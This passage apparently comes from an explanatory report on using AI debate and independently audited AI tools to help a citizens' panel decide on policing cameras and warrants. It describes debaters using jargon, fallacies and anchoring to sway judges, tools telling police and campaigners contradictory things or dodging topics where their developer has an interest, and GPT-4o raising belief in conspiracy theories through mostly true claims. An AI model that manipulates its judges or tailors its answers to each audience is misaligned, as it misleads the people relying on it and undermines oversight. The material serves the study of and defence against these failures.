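The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the people who read debates on their own started below 50% accuracy and would have reached about 50% just by guessing. After reading, they were still wrong 42% of the time. But a debate of this length takes only about three minutes to read, which suits a panel with one weekend. In another group, discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy, so the panel might do better to vote privately on factual questions as soon as it has read the arguments.

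Debate helps AI judges less reliably. Elasky and colleagues had a critic challenge another model's solutions to programming and logic problems in front of a weaker AI judge. This helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just accepting them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. A panellist could likewise ask an AI critic for one objection to a claim and then check the objection herself.

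Human judges are also vulnerable to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and identify the culprit. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (stressing its first claim so that it dominates later ones). These tricks moved judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of people identified the side using them. The researchers had kept only debates in which a trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

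The order of speakers mattered too. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The panel could reduce this effect by reversing the order at half the tables. People who explained their choice with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, so it might help to ask panellists which piece of evidence decided the matter for them. But careful readers may just be more likely to mention evidence.

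On a moral question, a debate can make sure the panel hears considerations a single adviser might leave out, such as the danger to a woman hiding from a violent husband. The verdict shows which case the panellists found stronger, but there is no independent way to tell whether they were right. If models argue better for positions they favour, one side may also have had the better advocate. To check for this, the organisers could use two different models and have them swap sides at half the tables. If the panellists at most tables prefer the same model whichever side it takes, they are probably responding more to its skill than to its case.

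### Letting outsiders test the tool

Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how these tools work and measure what they do, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Finnveden lists several tests that independent evaluators could run. They could measure what share of a tool's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it gives contradictory answers to different audiences. They could check whether it gives evasive answers on subjects where its developer has a commercial or political interest. They could also test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the tool.

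For the panel, an auditor might ask the tool the same question as a police officer and then as a campaigner, and compare the answers. She might also ask about cameras from two manufacturers, one of which does business with the tool's developer.

Counting a tool's false statements would reveal the least about whether it leads people towards the truth. When GPT-4o had instructions to use only true claims, 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were false, compared with 4.0% of its claims against them. An auditor would see almost no difference, but the conversations arguing for the theories raised belief in them, though they were mostly false, and the conversations arguing against them lowered it. To detect this, the auditor would have to test what people believe after using the tool, which takes longer and requires questions with known answers.

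Audits can find some faults in moral advice without settling what is right. If the tool tells the police that warrants are unnecessary and tells campaigners that they are essential, it is unreliable whichever answer is correct. But a tool can be consistent and open about its reasoning and still be wrong. The auditors' politics will influence what they see as one-sided, so Finnveden would have several institutions with different political loyalties check the same system. The police and the campaigners could each appoint an auditor to test the tool before the weekend, so that testing would take none of the panel's twelve hours. The panellists would need only a few minutes on Saturday morning to read where the two auditors disagreed.
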